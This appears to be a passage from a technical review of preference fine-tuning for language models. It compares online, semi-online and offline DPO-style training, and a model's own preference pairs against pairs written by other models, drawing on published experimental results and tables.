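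They then repeated the every-step version from a deliberately bad start, a model that had overfitted a fixed set of off-policy pairs. With plain sampling, the model moved rapidly away from the reference while its reward gains shrank. With PILAF, divergence from the reference fluctuated early in the run, but the model finished with a higher reward and much less divergence than with plain sampling.

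## Simulations and controlled runs that vary how fresh the samples are

Reference-sampled pairs go out of date as training changes the model. How quickly this happens and how much it harms the results can't be determined from the mathematics alone, but experiments can measure both. The cleanest experiments keep the prompts, the loss and the judge the same and change only when the model writes the responses, so any difference in the results is due to the timing.

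*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of mismatch between a model and its training pairs. The initial shift is there from the start when another model wrote the pairs, and the gradual shift grows as the model trains. Only new samples can remove the gradual shift.

### When the best responses are rare in the reference model

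In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues varied the freshness of samples by changing the batch size. The model writes a batch of responses, makes one update on each fixed-size portion of the batch, and then writes a new batch. Every update uses responses from the current model if a batch holds one portion, but if it holds four, the last update uses responses that are three updates old.

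The first experiment used a bandit, a task in which each choice earns an immediate reward and has no later consequences. A response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and its reward is the average of its tokens' rewards, which the researchers know exactly. One reward function peaks at tokens the reference model rarely picks, and the other peaks close to those it picks most often. The model was trained with best-of-N, which samples several responses and trains the model to imitate the one with the highest reward. For the same total number of samples, small, frequent batches did better under both reward functions. Stale samples slowed learning badly when the reward peaked at rarely picked tokens, but only mildly when it peaked near common ones.

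A small calculation shows why the position of the peak matters. Suppose a reference model's responses average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, shorter is better, and training imitates the shorter of two samples. If lengths follow a bell curve, the shorter one averages 172 words, and a model that keeps imitating the original pairs will settle at that average. If it then writes new pairs, the shorter ones average about 149 words, and in a third round about 129. Responses that were rare in one round become more common in the next. If the ideal length were 200 words, the first batch would already contain many good responses, and later batches would add little.

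Unlike imitation, DPO can extrapolate beyond its data, as in the earlier example of warmer answers, but nothing checks the extrapolation when the pairs are fixed. If training makes responses shorter, for example, a judge comparing fresh pairs can mark them down when they become too short. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for DPO in a simplified setting, where each fresh batch covers good responses better than the last.

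Tajwar and colleagues then moved to language models and rewarded them for the length of their responses. This let them train against a learned, imperfect reward model while knowing the true reward. They used PPO and split batches of 64 to 256 responses into portions of 64, so even the stalest samples were only three updates old.

In the Min Length task, the best response is the shortest possible, which the reference model seldom writes. Fresher samples produced shorter responses in fewer updates. In Mode Length, the best response has the average length in the data, 203, which is also typical of the reference model. Batch size made almost no difference to PPO in this task, and some of the freshest runs with other algorithms were unstable. Skew Length again rewards short responses, but the researchers cut 95% of the responses in the preference data to much shorter lengths, so the reward model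 was trained mostly on text unlike the reference model's. Fresher samples raised the scores given by the reward model much more in this task than in Min Length.

Tajwar and colleagues argue that ordinary preference training usually resembles the tasks where reward peaks far from the reference model's typical responses, because judges tend to favour responses much longer than typical ones. Their test on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark built to simulate human preferences, fits that view. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model served as the reference and wrote two responses per prompt, which a reward model labelled. Fresher samples again gave higher rewards, both with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, and with a method that imitates responses in proportion to their reward.

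Staleness can also come from making several updates on the same responses, and its effect depended on the algorithm. PPO did about as well with eight updates per response as with one, which the researchers attribute to PPO ignoring responses whose probability has already changed a lot. Best-of-N improved with two updates per response but got worse with many. These tests did not use DPO, so they don't measure how fast DPO's pairs go stale. The paper does report that fresh sampling and a loss that lowers the probability of bad responses, as DPO's does, have separate benefits that add up.

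### Online and offline training at the same distance from the reference

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran a longer series of tests to rule out explanations one at a time. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" judge on human choices and had it relabel the pairs in four public data sets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Offline training used those relabelled pairs. For online training, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then labelled new responses as the model being trained wrote them. The trained models and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters.

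Online training therefore had no extra information about the golden judge's preferences, and its labels were worse because they came from a small imitation of that judge. Both methods used IPO, which is closely related to DPO but aims for a set gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses instead of always rewarding a wider one.

The relabelled pairs were also close to samples from the reference model. The researchers had fine-tuned the starting model on both responses from every pair, so it had learned to write similar ones. They treat the data set as roughly equivalent to pairs with both responses drawn from this SFT model, which makes the comparison informative about reference sampling.

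A model that drifts further from its reference has had more opportunity to improve, so Tang and colleagues compared models at equal KL divergence. They used the golden judge to measure each model's win rate against a fixed, strong opponent. At the same divergence, online training generally had a higher win rate on all four data sets, and its best results were also higher. The advantage was large on summaries and helpfulness and smaller on harmlessness and chat. They tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so the tuning favoured offline training.

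Both methods improved at first, then got worse as the model moved further from the reference model. This is over-optimisation, in which the model learns to score well on an imperfect stand-in for the golden judge while its scores from the golden judge fall. Online training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

A simulated judge makes this design possible, because it can score any response at any moment by the same standard. But the results measure how well the models' responses score with an 11-billion-parameter network, and people might have judged the gap differently. The researchers also tested on training prompts, so the win rates don't show how the models handle new ones.

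### Replaying the online data in a different order

Online training might outperform offline training simply because it sees a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and used the collection as an offline data set. A run of 4,000 updates with 32 pairs each yields 128,000 pairs. Replaying the pairs in their original order closely reproduced the online run, as expected, because the model started from the same weights and saw the same data. But losing just one or two batches made the learning curves diverge widely.

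The next run used the pairs from the online run in shuffled order. It still included every response, even the best late ones, but the model no longer trained on each pair at the stage when it would have written it. On three of the four data sets, most of the online advantage disappeared, so coverage alone could not explain that advantage. On general chat, the shuffled run came close to the online one, so order mattered less there.

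Shuffling the data slightly did not hurt performance, but as the researchers shuffled it more, performance eventually dropped considerably. The pairs needed to be recent but did not have to come from the current model.

The effect also depended on the loss. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better response in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as online data. This is likely because imitation always pulls the model toward a good response, whatever the model currently does. A contrastive loss like IPO also lowers the probability of the worse response. If the model has already stopped writing that response, lowering its probability further corrects no mistake and may shift probability to other poor responses.

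### Why pairs from a better model helped less

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the gap arose because the offline responses were too poor. They sampled both responses in each pair from the final online model, which had a very high win rate, and had the golden judge label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting model, even with 20,000 updates.

The earlier three-answer example, in which the reference model gives curt answers 60% of the time, shows how this can happen. Suppose a strong model writes the answers in the pairs and is never curt, so every pair compares an adequate answer with a thorough one. With a beta of 1, DPO can learn the right ratio between those two, but the pairs contain no information about curt answers. If curt answers stay at 60%, the trained model gives adequate answers 21% of the time and thorough answers 19% of the time. Its average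 reward is 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the reference model and 1.06 at the optimum.

The model never learns directly that curt answers are bad, because only a pair containing a curt answer can teach that. In a real model, shared parameters might reduce the curt answers anyway, but Tang and colleagues' result suggests that this didn't happen much. The result also contradicts the theoretical prediction that offline training should improve on whichever model wrote the pairs, since the trained model performed far worse than that model. The researchers suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the data include every possible response.

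Two further mixtures used a checkpoint from 800 updates into the online run. Pairing its responses with the final model's gave a clearer difference in quality but also didn't help. Pairing them with the original SFT model's responses worked much better. These pairs performed about as well as the original, nearly reference-sampled pairs, and which of the two sets did better varied by data set.

Having at least one response from the starting model thus mattered more than having two good ones. From such a pair, the model can learn to improve on something it currently does. This result is the most direct experimental support for reference sampling, but it also shows the method's limit. Once training has removed the reference model's common mistakes, the trained model makes new ones that the fixed pairs don't contain. Online training keeps collecting those new mistakes, which is probably why it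 still performed better.

### Good judges of pairs, worse writers

A model trained with DPO or IPO can also act as a classifier by picking the response with the higher implicit reward. Tang and colleagues tested whether offline models wrote worse responses because they had learned to classify badly. Offline models picked the right response in 60% to 70% of the original pairs and online models in about 50% or fewer, yet the online models wrote better responses. Among the offline models, accuracy had little relation to win rate.

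The loss constrains only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so a model can learn to rank a pair correctly while becoming less likely to write either response. In these experiments the chosen responses did become less probable, most of all in offline training. In online training the pairs keep changing, so the model gets little practice on any fixed set, but each update uses responses that it is likely to write.

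None of the trained models, online or offline, could reliably pick the better of two of its own responses. A model at the theoretical optimum would do this well, at least if its judge ranked responses consistently, so the models were all still far from that optimum. A developer who tracks only accuracy on stored pairs could therefore see steady progress while the model's writing gets no better.

Tang and colleagues repeated some runs with models of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters while keeping the small preference model. The difference between online and offline training shrank, but slowly. Shuffled online data caught up faster, closing much of its gap on two of the three tasks. Larger models may therefore be less sensitive to the order of the pairs but still benefit from the responses that online training collects. The evidence is thin because the researchers had to cut the batch size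 and the number of updates for the larger models.

### A comparison with human raters

Guo and colleagues used DPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 online and offline. The online model trained on two fresh responses at every step, judged by a large PaLM 2, while the offline model trained on stored responses with human labels. On summaries, human raters preferred the online model 64% of the time and the offline one 8%, with ties in the rest. The online model also won clearly on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the advantage on summaries held for IPO and another contrastive loss. In an automatic evaluation, the offline model's win rate fell sharply after about 3,500 updates while the online model's kept rising.

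The result is less conclusive about freshness than it looks, because the judge and the source of the responses changed along with the timing. In a further test, where the online judge was no bigger than the model in training, people rated the finished model 3.41 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.46 for the offline model and 3.95 for the online model with the large judge. Fresh samples labeled by a weak judge therefore brought no visible gain over old samples labeled by humans, and a good judge may have produced much of the large advantage in the main comparison.

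### Refreshing the samples at intervals

Slightly stale samples did no harm in Tang and colleagues' shuffling test, so training might not need new ones at every update. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this directly in 2025 with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared semi-online runs, in which the generator periodically receives new weights, with runs that sampled from the reference model and with fully online runs.

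For mathematics, a program checked each final answer, and each pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution. For general instructions, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with a baseline's on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Model that writes the responses | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
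|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Starting model throughout | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Refreshed every 5 updates | – | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Current model at every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

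The first three columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the last two give scores from GPT-4o. Training on reference-sampled pairs improved every score. It produced a little over half of the gain from fully online training on Math500, and about a quarter on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval share was nearly half when an older version of GPT-4 was the judge, so the size of the shortfall depends on the judge, but there was a shortfall with both.

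Occasional refreshing closed nearly all of the gap. On mathematics, a generator up to 100 updates out of date did as well as one that was always current. The small differences among the refreshed runs are mostly within the margin of error, which is about five points on AMC23. The score of 43.0 on Arena-Hard with a refresh every 10 updates is unusually low, but there was no such drop with the older judge.

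The mathematics runs don't isolate the effect of freshness. In the semi-online and online versions, the researchers updated the reference model along with the generator, while in the offline version they kept it fixed, so either change could have helped. The instruction runs are a cleaner comparison because the reference model stayed fixed throughout, and the gap there was larger. However, the reward model used in those runs favoured length, so the trained models learned to write longer responses. The researchers corrected for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep, and AlpacaEval also adjusts for it, but neither correction is perfect. The mathematics results don't have this problem because a program checked the answers.

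How long samples stay usable depends on how fast the model changes, so a refresh interval that works in one project may not work in another. Refreshing the samples every 100 updates worked on mathematics but was too unstable on instructions. The instruction runs used a beta of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which holds the model less firmly to its reference. They also used only 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates went through the full set about three times.

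The choice between DPO and reinforcement learning mattered less than refreshing the samples. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several responses to a prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. A model trained with online GRPO reached 58.1% on Math500, about the same as with online DPO.

On mathematics, the models trained on fresher samples (online and semi-online) lost much of their entropy, a measure of how varied their next-token choices are. A model with little variety writes near-identical responses, which leaves a judge with less to compare. Offline training showed no such drop, but the researchers measured entropy on the generator's responses, and the offline generator never changed, so the offline models may have narrowed just as much without it showing. Adding a term to the loss function to hold entropy steady did not work reliably.

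Semi-online training is also easier to organise, because between refreshes the generator can write responses to many prompts in parallel without waiting for the trained model. *Humanline* (2025) used the same arrangement for its online DPO runs because sampling at every step was slower and gave worse results. The paper also found that training on offline data could match online training after a change to the loss, so part of the offline disadvantage may come from DPO's loss rather than the age of the pairs.

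### How much staleness newer methods tolerate

Generating text is slow, so large training systems that wait for fresh samples leave expensive processors idle. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this wait by running generation and training at the same time, which meant the model always learned from slightly outdated responses. Results worsened as the responses got older. Online DPO was the most robust to this of the methods compared, and larger models were more robust than smaller ones.

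Later work has mostly used reinforcement learning on mathematics and other reasoning problems. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, explain why stale samples can make it unstable. To correct for a response's age, many methods multiply its influence by a ratio, its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older model that wrote it. For long responses this ratio can become enormous. If the current model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the ratio is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. The standard measure of the damage is the effective sample size:

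$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the ratio for response $i$. In a batch of 64 responses, if 63 have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 131, the effective sample size is about 2.2, so one response accounts for most of the update. Huang and colleagues found that a sharp drop in effective sample size reliably predicts noisy updates. They lower the learning rate when it falls, use one other correction, and report stable training on samples up to 128 updates old.

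DPO's loss contains no such ratio, which may be one reason online DPO tolerated old samples well in Noukhovitch and colleagues' comparison, although their experiments don't isolate the cause.

Other reinforcement learning results differ on how old samples can be before performance drops. *Part II* (2025), which describes the ROLL Flash training system, found almost no drop on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model when generation lagged moderately behind training. *GAC* (2026) used samples 16 updates old on a model of the same size. Established methods for handling old data scored four to five points below fresh sampling, while its own correction, which controls how the gradients from successive updates line up, scored 53.7% against 53.8% for fresh sampling. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that an off-policy method equalled or beat on-policy GRPO on competition mathematics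 and code. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) used a loss designed for old samples and improved on online DPO in both speed and performance on preference training, one of its tasks.

These methods weaken the claim that training needs fresh samples, because they show that a suitable loss can make good use of samples that are tens of updates old, and sometimes more than a hundred. But they still refresh their samples during training, whereas a reference-sampled data set stays fixed, so its pairs are thousands of updates old by the end of a long run.

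The newer experiments also use larger models, with eight or nine billion parameters rather than about one billion, but these are still far smaller than the leading models. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that larger models tolerate stale samples better, which suggests that the penalty for reference sampling might shrink with scale, but Tang and colleagues saw it shrink only slowly.

### Two cases where old pairs did better

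*CroCo* (2026) compared offline and online DPO on EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, using the same reward model to label the preference pairs for both. Offline training raised the average score on Danish tasks by about 0.6 within 200 updates and held the gain. Online training stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and fluctuated much more.

*CroCo*'s explanation is a feedback loop. In online training, the reward model keeps scoring the model's latest responses, so the model learns to exploit whatever the reward model overvalues. In offline training, the reward model labels the data once, so the trained model can't adapt to its errors in the same way. The growing response lengths in Lanchantin and colleagues' runs show that the feedback loop does occur. But fresh samples still gave better results in those runs, even with a separate reward model, so the loop can't be a general objection to online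 training. *CroCo* also cites Pan and colleagues' proof about imitation of the chosen responses, but that proof doesn't cover runs in which the current model writes both responses in each pair.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) offers a more specific explanation. A weak language model labeled the preference pairs used to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a variant of DPO. Training on stored pairs consistently beat training on fresh ones. The judge had learned from data like the stored pairs, and the trained model's own responses differed from that data, so the judge's labels were more reliable on the stored responses.

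Tang and colleagues had measured a milder form of this problem. Their small preference model became less accurate as the online model moved away from the preference model's training data, but it remained accurate enough for online training to outperform offline training. Fresh samples keep the pairs close to what the trained model currently writes, but they can also move the pairs outside the range where the judge is accurate. Refreshing is therefore worthwhile with a strong judge or an exact checker, but a developer with a weak judge may do better to stay with reference-sampled pairs, provided that the judge is reliable on the reference model's writing.

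Refreshing the samples also can't supply what the model never writes. If the model never solves a certain kind of problem, for example, none of the new pairs will contain a correct solution. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes online preference training as reshaping a model's existing behaviour more than extending it.

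## Comparisons of the model's own pairs with pairs from other models

Pairs from other models can contain good responses that a model would never write, but they may lack the mistakes it makes. Several groups have measured the net effect by keeping the prompts and the judge fixed and changing which model wrote the responses. Below, a model's own pairs are those sampled from its reference model, and borrowed pairs are those from other models.

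### The better source depends on the model

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* compared models' own pairs with pairs from other models, using three main models. Meta had already put Llama-3-8B-Instruct through preference training. Zephyr (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) had received only supervised fine-tuning, which the researchers did themselves for Phi-2. The pairs from other models came from UltraFeedback. To create its own pairs, each model wrote two responses to every UltraFeedback prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both sets.

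Each model was trained with DPO for two rounds, in all four possible sequences of own and borrowed pairs. At the start of each round, the current model became the reference, and if the round used own pairs, it also wrote them.

The researchers scored the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer to each instruction with an answer from GPT-4, and the win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers the model's answer. GPT-4 Turbo tends to favour long answers, so the length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. All AlpacaEval win rates below are length-controlled.

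| Training | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Borrowed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Borrowed, then borrowed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Borrowed, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then borrowed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 gained more from its own pairs at every stage. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from other models' pairs as from its own in the first round, but after that round its own pairs helped far more. Zephyr performed slightly worse after two rounds on its own pairs than after one round on pairs from other models.

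Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B did better with pairs from other models in every comparison. Phi-2's scores changed very little, though, and with 805 prompts a win rate of 5% has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points, so the Phi-2 results are weak evidence on their own. Pythia never scored above 3%.

The researchers explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, a model has learned little about the judge's preferences and rarely writes good responses, so it benefits from training on diverse responses. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model already writes fairly well and benefits more from high-quality responses. On this account, Llama-3 began in the second stage, Zephyr entered it after a round of training on pairs from other models, and Phi-2 never reached it.

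They also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, to separate the effect of these properties from the effect of who wrote the pairs. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs raised Zephyr only to 13.5, about the same as its own pairs did, so UltraFeedback's advantage in that round can't have come simply from its pairs not being Zephyr's own. After a first round on UltraFeedback, training on the Llama-3 pairs raised Zephyr to 29.3, compared with 23.8 for more training on UltraFeedback and 33.3 for training on its own pairs.

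The researchers conclude that UltraFeedback's diversity helped early on and the quality of Llama-3's responses helped later. Their evidence on quality is reasonable because GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama-3 response to UltraFeedback's chosen response about 59% of the time, after correcting for length. Their measure of diversity is cruder. It is based on the difference in log-probability between a pair's two responses, which can be large simply because one response is longer.

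Part of the second-round result may have a simpler explanation, which is that the Llama-3 pairs helped because they were new to the model. The paper describes only one set of UltraFeedback pairs, so a model trained on UltraFeedback in both rounds apparently saw the same pairs twice. Zephyr gained 3.0 points from UltraFeedback when it had already trained on it, but 8.5 points when its first round had used its own pairs.

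The comparison between Zephyr's own pairs and Llama-3's doesn't have this problem, since both sets were new to Zephyr in that round. Training on its own pairs raised Zephyr's score by 12.5 points, compared with 8.6 for Llama-3's pairs. Better writing probably doesn't explain the difference, because Zephyr scored 20.8 when it wrote its pairs, below Llama-3's 24.6. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can benefit from pairs because it wrote them, at least once it writes reasonably well.

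### Predicting which source will help

The researchers also propose a test for choosing the source of the pairs, called the boundary score. For each prompt, the judge makes four comparisons, matching each of the model's own two responses against each of the two borrowed ones. The score is the share of comparisons that the model's own responses win. The researchers recommend using the model's own pairs if the score is above 0.5 and borrowed pairs if it is below 0.5. They ran the test on 2,000 prompts and estimate that it takes about 3% as much computation as one pass through the training data.

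They derive the test from an ideal distribution in which a response's probability is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. The better source is the one whose ranking of responses by probability more closely matches the ideal's. They assume that each source always gives its own responses a higher probability than the other source's. Under that assumption, the model's ranking agrees with the judge's exactly when the judge prefers the model's response, so the agreement rate equals the share of wins. The calculation leaves out how well a source ranks its own responses against each other, which training on a model's own pairs depends on.

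In practice, the boundary score shows whether the judge prefers the model's writing to the available data. It correctly identified the better source for 14 of the 15 starting points across the five models, though four of those differences were smaller than one point. Llama-3 began with a score of 0.62, Zephyr with 0.40 and Phi-2 with 0.23.

The boundary score's wrong prediction came after Zephyr's first round of training on its own pairs. The score was 0.58, which favoured another round on its own pairs, but that added only 5.5 points, while training on pairs from other models added 8.5. The researchers attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's responses, which won 46% of the time against UltraFeedback's chosen responses in a separate comparison judged by GPT-4 Turbo. That comparison was a harder test than the boundary score, which also uses UltraFeedback's rejected responses. The score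 also doesn't reflect what the model has already trained on, and Zephyr had not yet trained on the pairs from other models.

The test failed more seriously with the SLiC-HF loss. Like DPO, SLiC-HF trains on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, but it stops widening the gap between their log-probabilities once the gap reaches a set margin. A round on pairs from other models raised Llama-3's win rate from 24.6 to 28.9. The boundary score was then 0.66, but a round on its own pairs lowered the win rate to 12.7. The same two rounds under DPO had raised it to 40.6.

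The researchers suggest that the difference between the losses may be responsible, but they don't investigate the cause. The collapsed run shows that sampling pairs from the reference model isn't enough to keep training stable, since the reference model had written every pair in the round that failed, but one run can't show how common the problem is. Llama-3 reached 39.5 without trouble after two rounds on its own pairs with the same loss.

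### The quality of the chosen responses

Pairs from other models vary a great deal. Pan and colleagues tested whether the chosen or the rejected response in a pair matters more, starting from an 8-billion-parameter SFT model from the Tülu 3 project. They collected five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked each prompt's responses from best to worst.

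Varying the rejected response had little effect when the chosen response was always the best one. The win rate was 36.5 with the worst response rejected and 33.6 with the second best rejected. When the rejected response was always the worst one, the win rate fell from 36.5 with the best response chosen to 25.8 with the second worst chosen. The untrained model scored 12.7. The rejected responses varied over a wider range of reward scores than the chosen ones, so a larger change in quality doesn't explain why varying the chosen response had the larger effect.

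A further experiment measured the effect of the gap in quality between the two responses in a pair. With the chosen responses unchanged, shrinking the average gap from 3.5 reward points to 1.9 lowered the win rate by only 1.4 points. Raising the quality of the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same increased the win rate by 7 to 9 points. The researchers think a large gap helps mostly because it usually comes with a better chosen response.

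Weak models may gain so little from their own pairs because their samples are of limited quality. Phi-2 wrote just two responses per prompt, and its judge could only pick the better of two poor ones.

Pan and colleagues also replaced some of the pairs from other models with pairs that included a response from the starting model. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, the starting model wrote eight responses. The researchers paired the best of the eight with the chosen response from the original pair, and the reward model decided which of the two was better. Replacing 10% of the pairs raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 when the rest of the data had good chosen responses, and from 25.8 to 27.7 when it had poorer ones. The second gain may be even smaller, because a dataset with the same reported quality scored 26.7 elsewhere in the paper.

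Raising the share from 10% to 20% added nothing in either case. In the better data set, with a 10% share, scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, rose from 80.8 to 82.2, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

The experiment shows that a small amount of the model's own writing can help, but it doesn't show why. Each new pair contained two good responses, whereas the original pair contrasted a good response with a much worse one, so the replacement changed the difficulty of the comparison as well as its source. Because the reference model wrote only one response in each new pair, the result provides little evidence about pairs it writes entirely.

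Pan and colleagues warn, citing two earlier papers, that too much on-policy data destabilises training. Their own runs stop at 20%, so the mixtures can't test this either. *SIMPLEMIX* trained the same Tülu model entirely on its own pairs and got a win rate of 15.2, compared with 14.2 for pairs from other models and 8.5 before training. Together with Llama-3's steady gains over two rounds, this shows that a high share of own pairs doesn't by itself cause a collapse. The SLiC-HF run is an example of the instability they warn about, but changing the loss was enough to avoid it.

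### When preference training becomes imitation

The theorem of Pan and colleagues on DPO with fixed chosen responses and freshly sampled rejected ones helps explain why the chosen response matters so much in borrowed data. When beta is small, the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left(-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right]\right)$$

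The first term in the large brackets is the loss for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The second is a KL penalty, with a weight of only 0.05 when beta is 0.1.

The imitation term dominates because the downward pushes on the model's own samples largely cancel out. The KL penalty arises because DPO gives a pair more weight when the rejected response has a higher implicit reward. Training therefore pushes down hardest on samples whose probability has risen furthest above the reference model's.

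Pan and colleagues tested the theorem by comparing this form of DPO with plain supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. On UltraFeedback, DPO with fresh rejected responses had a win rate of 37.6, compared with 35.8 for fine-tuning. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 data set, the win rates were 19.0 and 18.7. Scores on four other benchmarks were also close. DPO was slightly ahead on nine of the ten measures across the two data sets, so the rejected responses may have contributed a little.

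Ordinary offline DPO on the best and worst responses from other models scored 36.5, between the two UltraFeedback results. So in this experiment, imitating good answers accounts for nearly all of what DPO achieved with other models' data.

With reference-sampled pairs, the model has written both responses, so the upward and downward pushes would each average to zero at the first step if the labels were random. Everything the model learns at that step therefore has to come from the judge's choices. This protects it from copying another model's style for no reason, but it also means the model has very little to learn from if the judge is weak.

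### Giving more weight to text the model might write

Another way to use borrowed pairs is to train mostly on those that resemble the model's own writing. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, imagine sampling endless pairs from the current model and keeping only those that already appear, with labels, in the borrowed data set. Each stored pair would appear in proportion to the product of the model's probabilities for its two responses. Multiplying each pair's loss by that product would therefore imitate on-policy training without generating any text.

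The raw product is useless for long responses, because it is tiny and varies enormously from pair to pair. Zhou and colleagues instead use an average over tokens:

$$w(x,y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_t}{\sum_v q_t(v)^2}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, $q_t(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$ after reading the text before it, and $p_t$ is that probability for the token that the response actually contains. The sum in the denominator runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and gives the average probability of a token that the model samples. Dividing by this average keeps the weights of the model's own responses similar whether the model is confident or unsure.

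For example, suppose the model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The denominator is 0.68, so the likely token contributes a factor of 1.18 and the unlikely one 0.29. If every choice in a long response had these probabilities, the model's own samples would have a weight of about 0.89, and a borrowed response that used the unlikely token half the time would have a weight of about 0.59. The loss on each pair is multiplied by the weights of both its responses, but training treats the weights as constants.

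On UltraFeedback's pairs, which other models wrote, this reweighting raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 20.6 under DPO to 24.4, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 28.2 to 33.8. These are averages over five runs, and the gains are much larger than the spread between runs. Without the denominator, Mistral's win rate was 22.0.

Zhou and colleagues then applied the weight to only one response in each pair. Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as weighting by both. Weighting by the chosen response alone was worse than weighting by both in every case and worse than ordinary DPO in most. They conclude that the rejected response should resemble the model's own writing, but that this matters less for the chosen one.

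Zhou and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the rejected response matters little, but the two groups varied different things. Pan and colleagues changed the quality of the rejected responses, while Zhou and colleagues weighted each pair by how likely the model was to write the rejected response. A model learns little from a bad answer it would never give, however bad that answer is. Tang and colleagues' online experiments support this, since pairs that included a response from the starting model worked much better than pairs from two later, stronger versions.

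The reweighting can't add responses that are missing from the data. Zhou and colleagues also tried a hybrid data set. For each prompt, the SFT model wrote five responses, and GPT-4 Turbo added a sixth and scored all six. They then chose a high-scoring response and rejected a lower-scoring one. Ordinary DPO on this set reached 37.9 with Mistral and 44.2 with Llama-3, and reweighting raised these to 42.0 and 45.8.

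The hybrid data improved the win rate far more than the reweighting did, but the comparison favours the hybrid data. GPT-4 Turbo wrote some of the training responses, labelled all of them, wrote the baseline answers on AlpacaEval and judged the results. A model that learned to sound like GPT-4 Turbo could therefore win more often without becoming generally better. On hybrid data, Llama-3 also scored lower on GSM8K with reweighting (66.7) than with DPO (75.1).

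Zhou and colleagues used their reweighted loss to compare the two sources directly. Llama-3 did better with its own pairs, while Mistral did slightly better with pairs from other models. The researchers attribute the difference to the quality of the starting models. This agrees with the results for Llama-3 and Zephyr, which is a fine-tuned Mistral model.

### Mixing whole pairs

*SIMPLEMIX* takes half of its training pairs from the SFT model and half from existing data, then trains with ordinary DPO. Every method compared used the same number of pairs. A 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled the responses.

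| Training data | Tülu, UltraFeedback | Tülu, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed pairs | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| Own pairs | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| Equal mixture | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

HelpSteer2 is another public preference data set. Both models have 8 billion parameters. The model's own pairs and the borrowed pairs performed nearly equally well in all four comparisons, but mixing them worked better than using either alone. The paper's headline gain of 6.03 points is the average for the Tülu model, while the average for Llama-3.1 is about 3.0 points.

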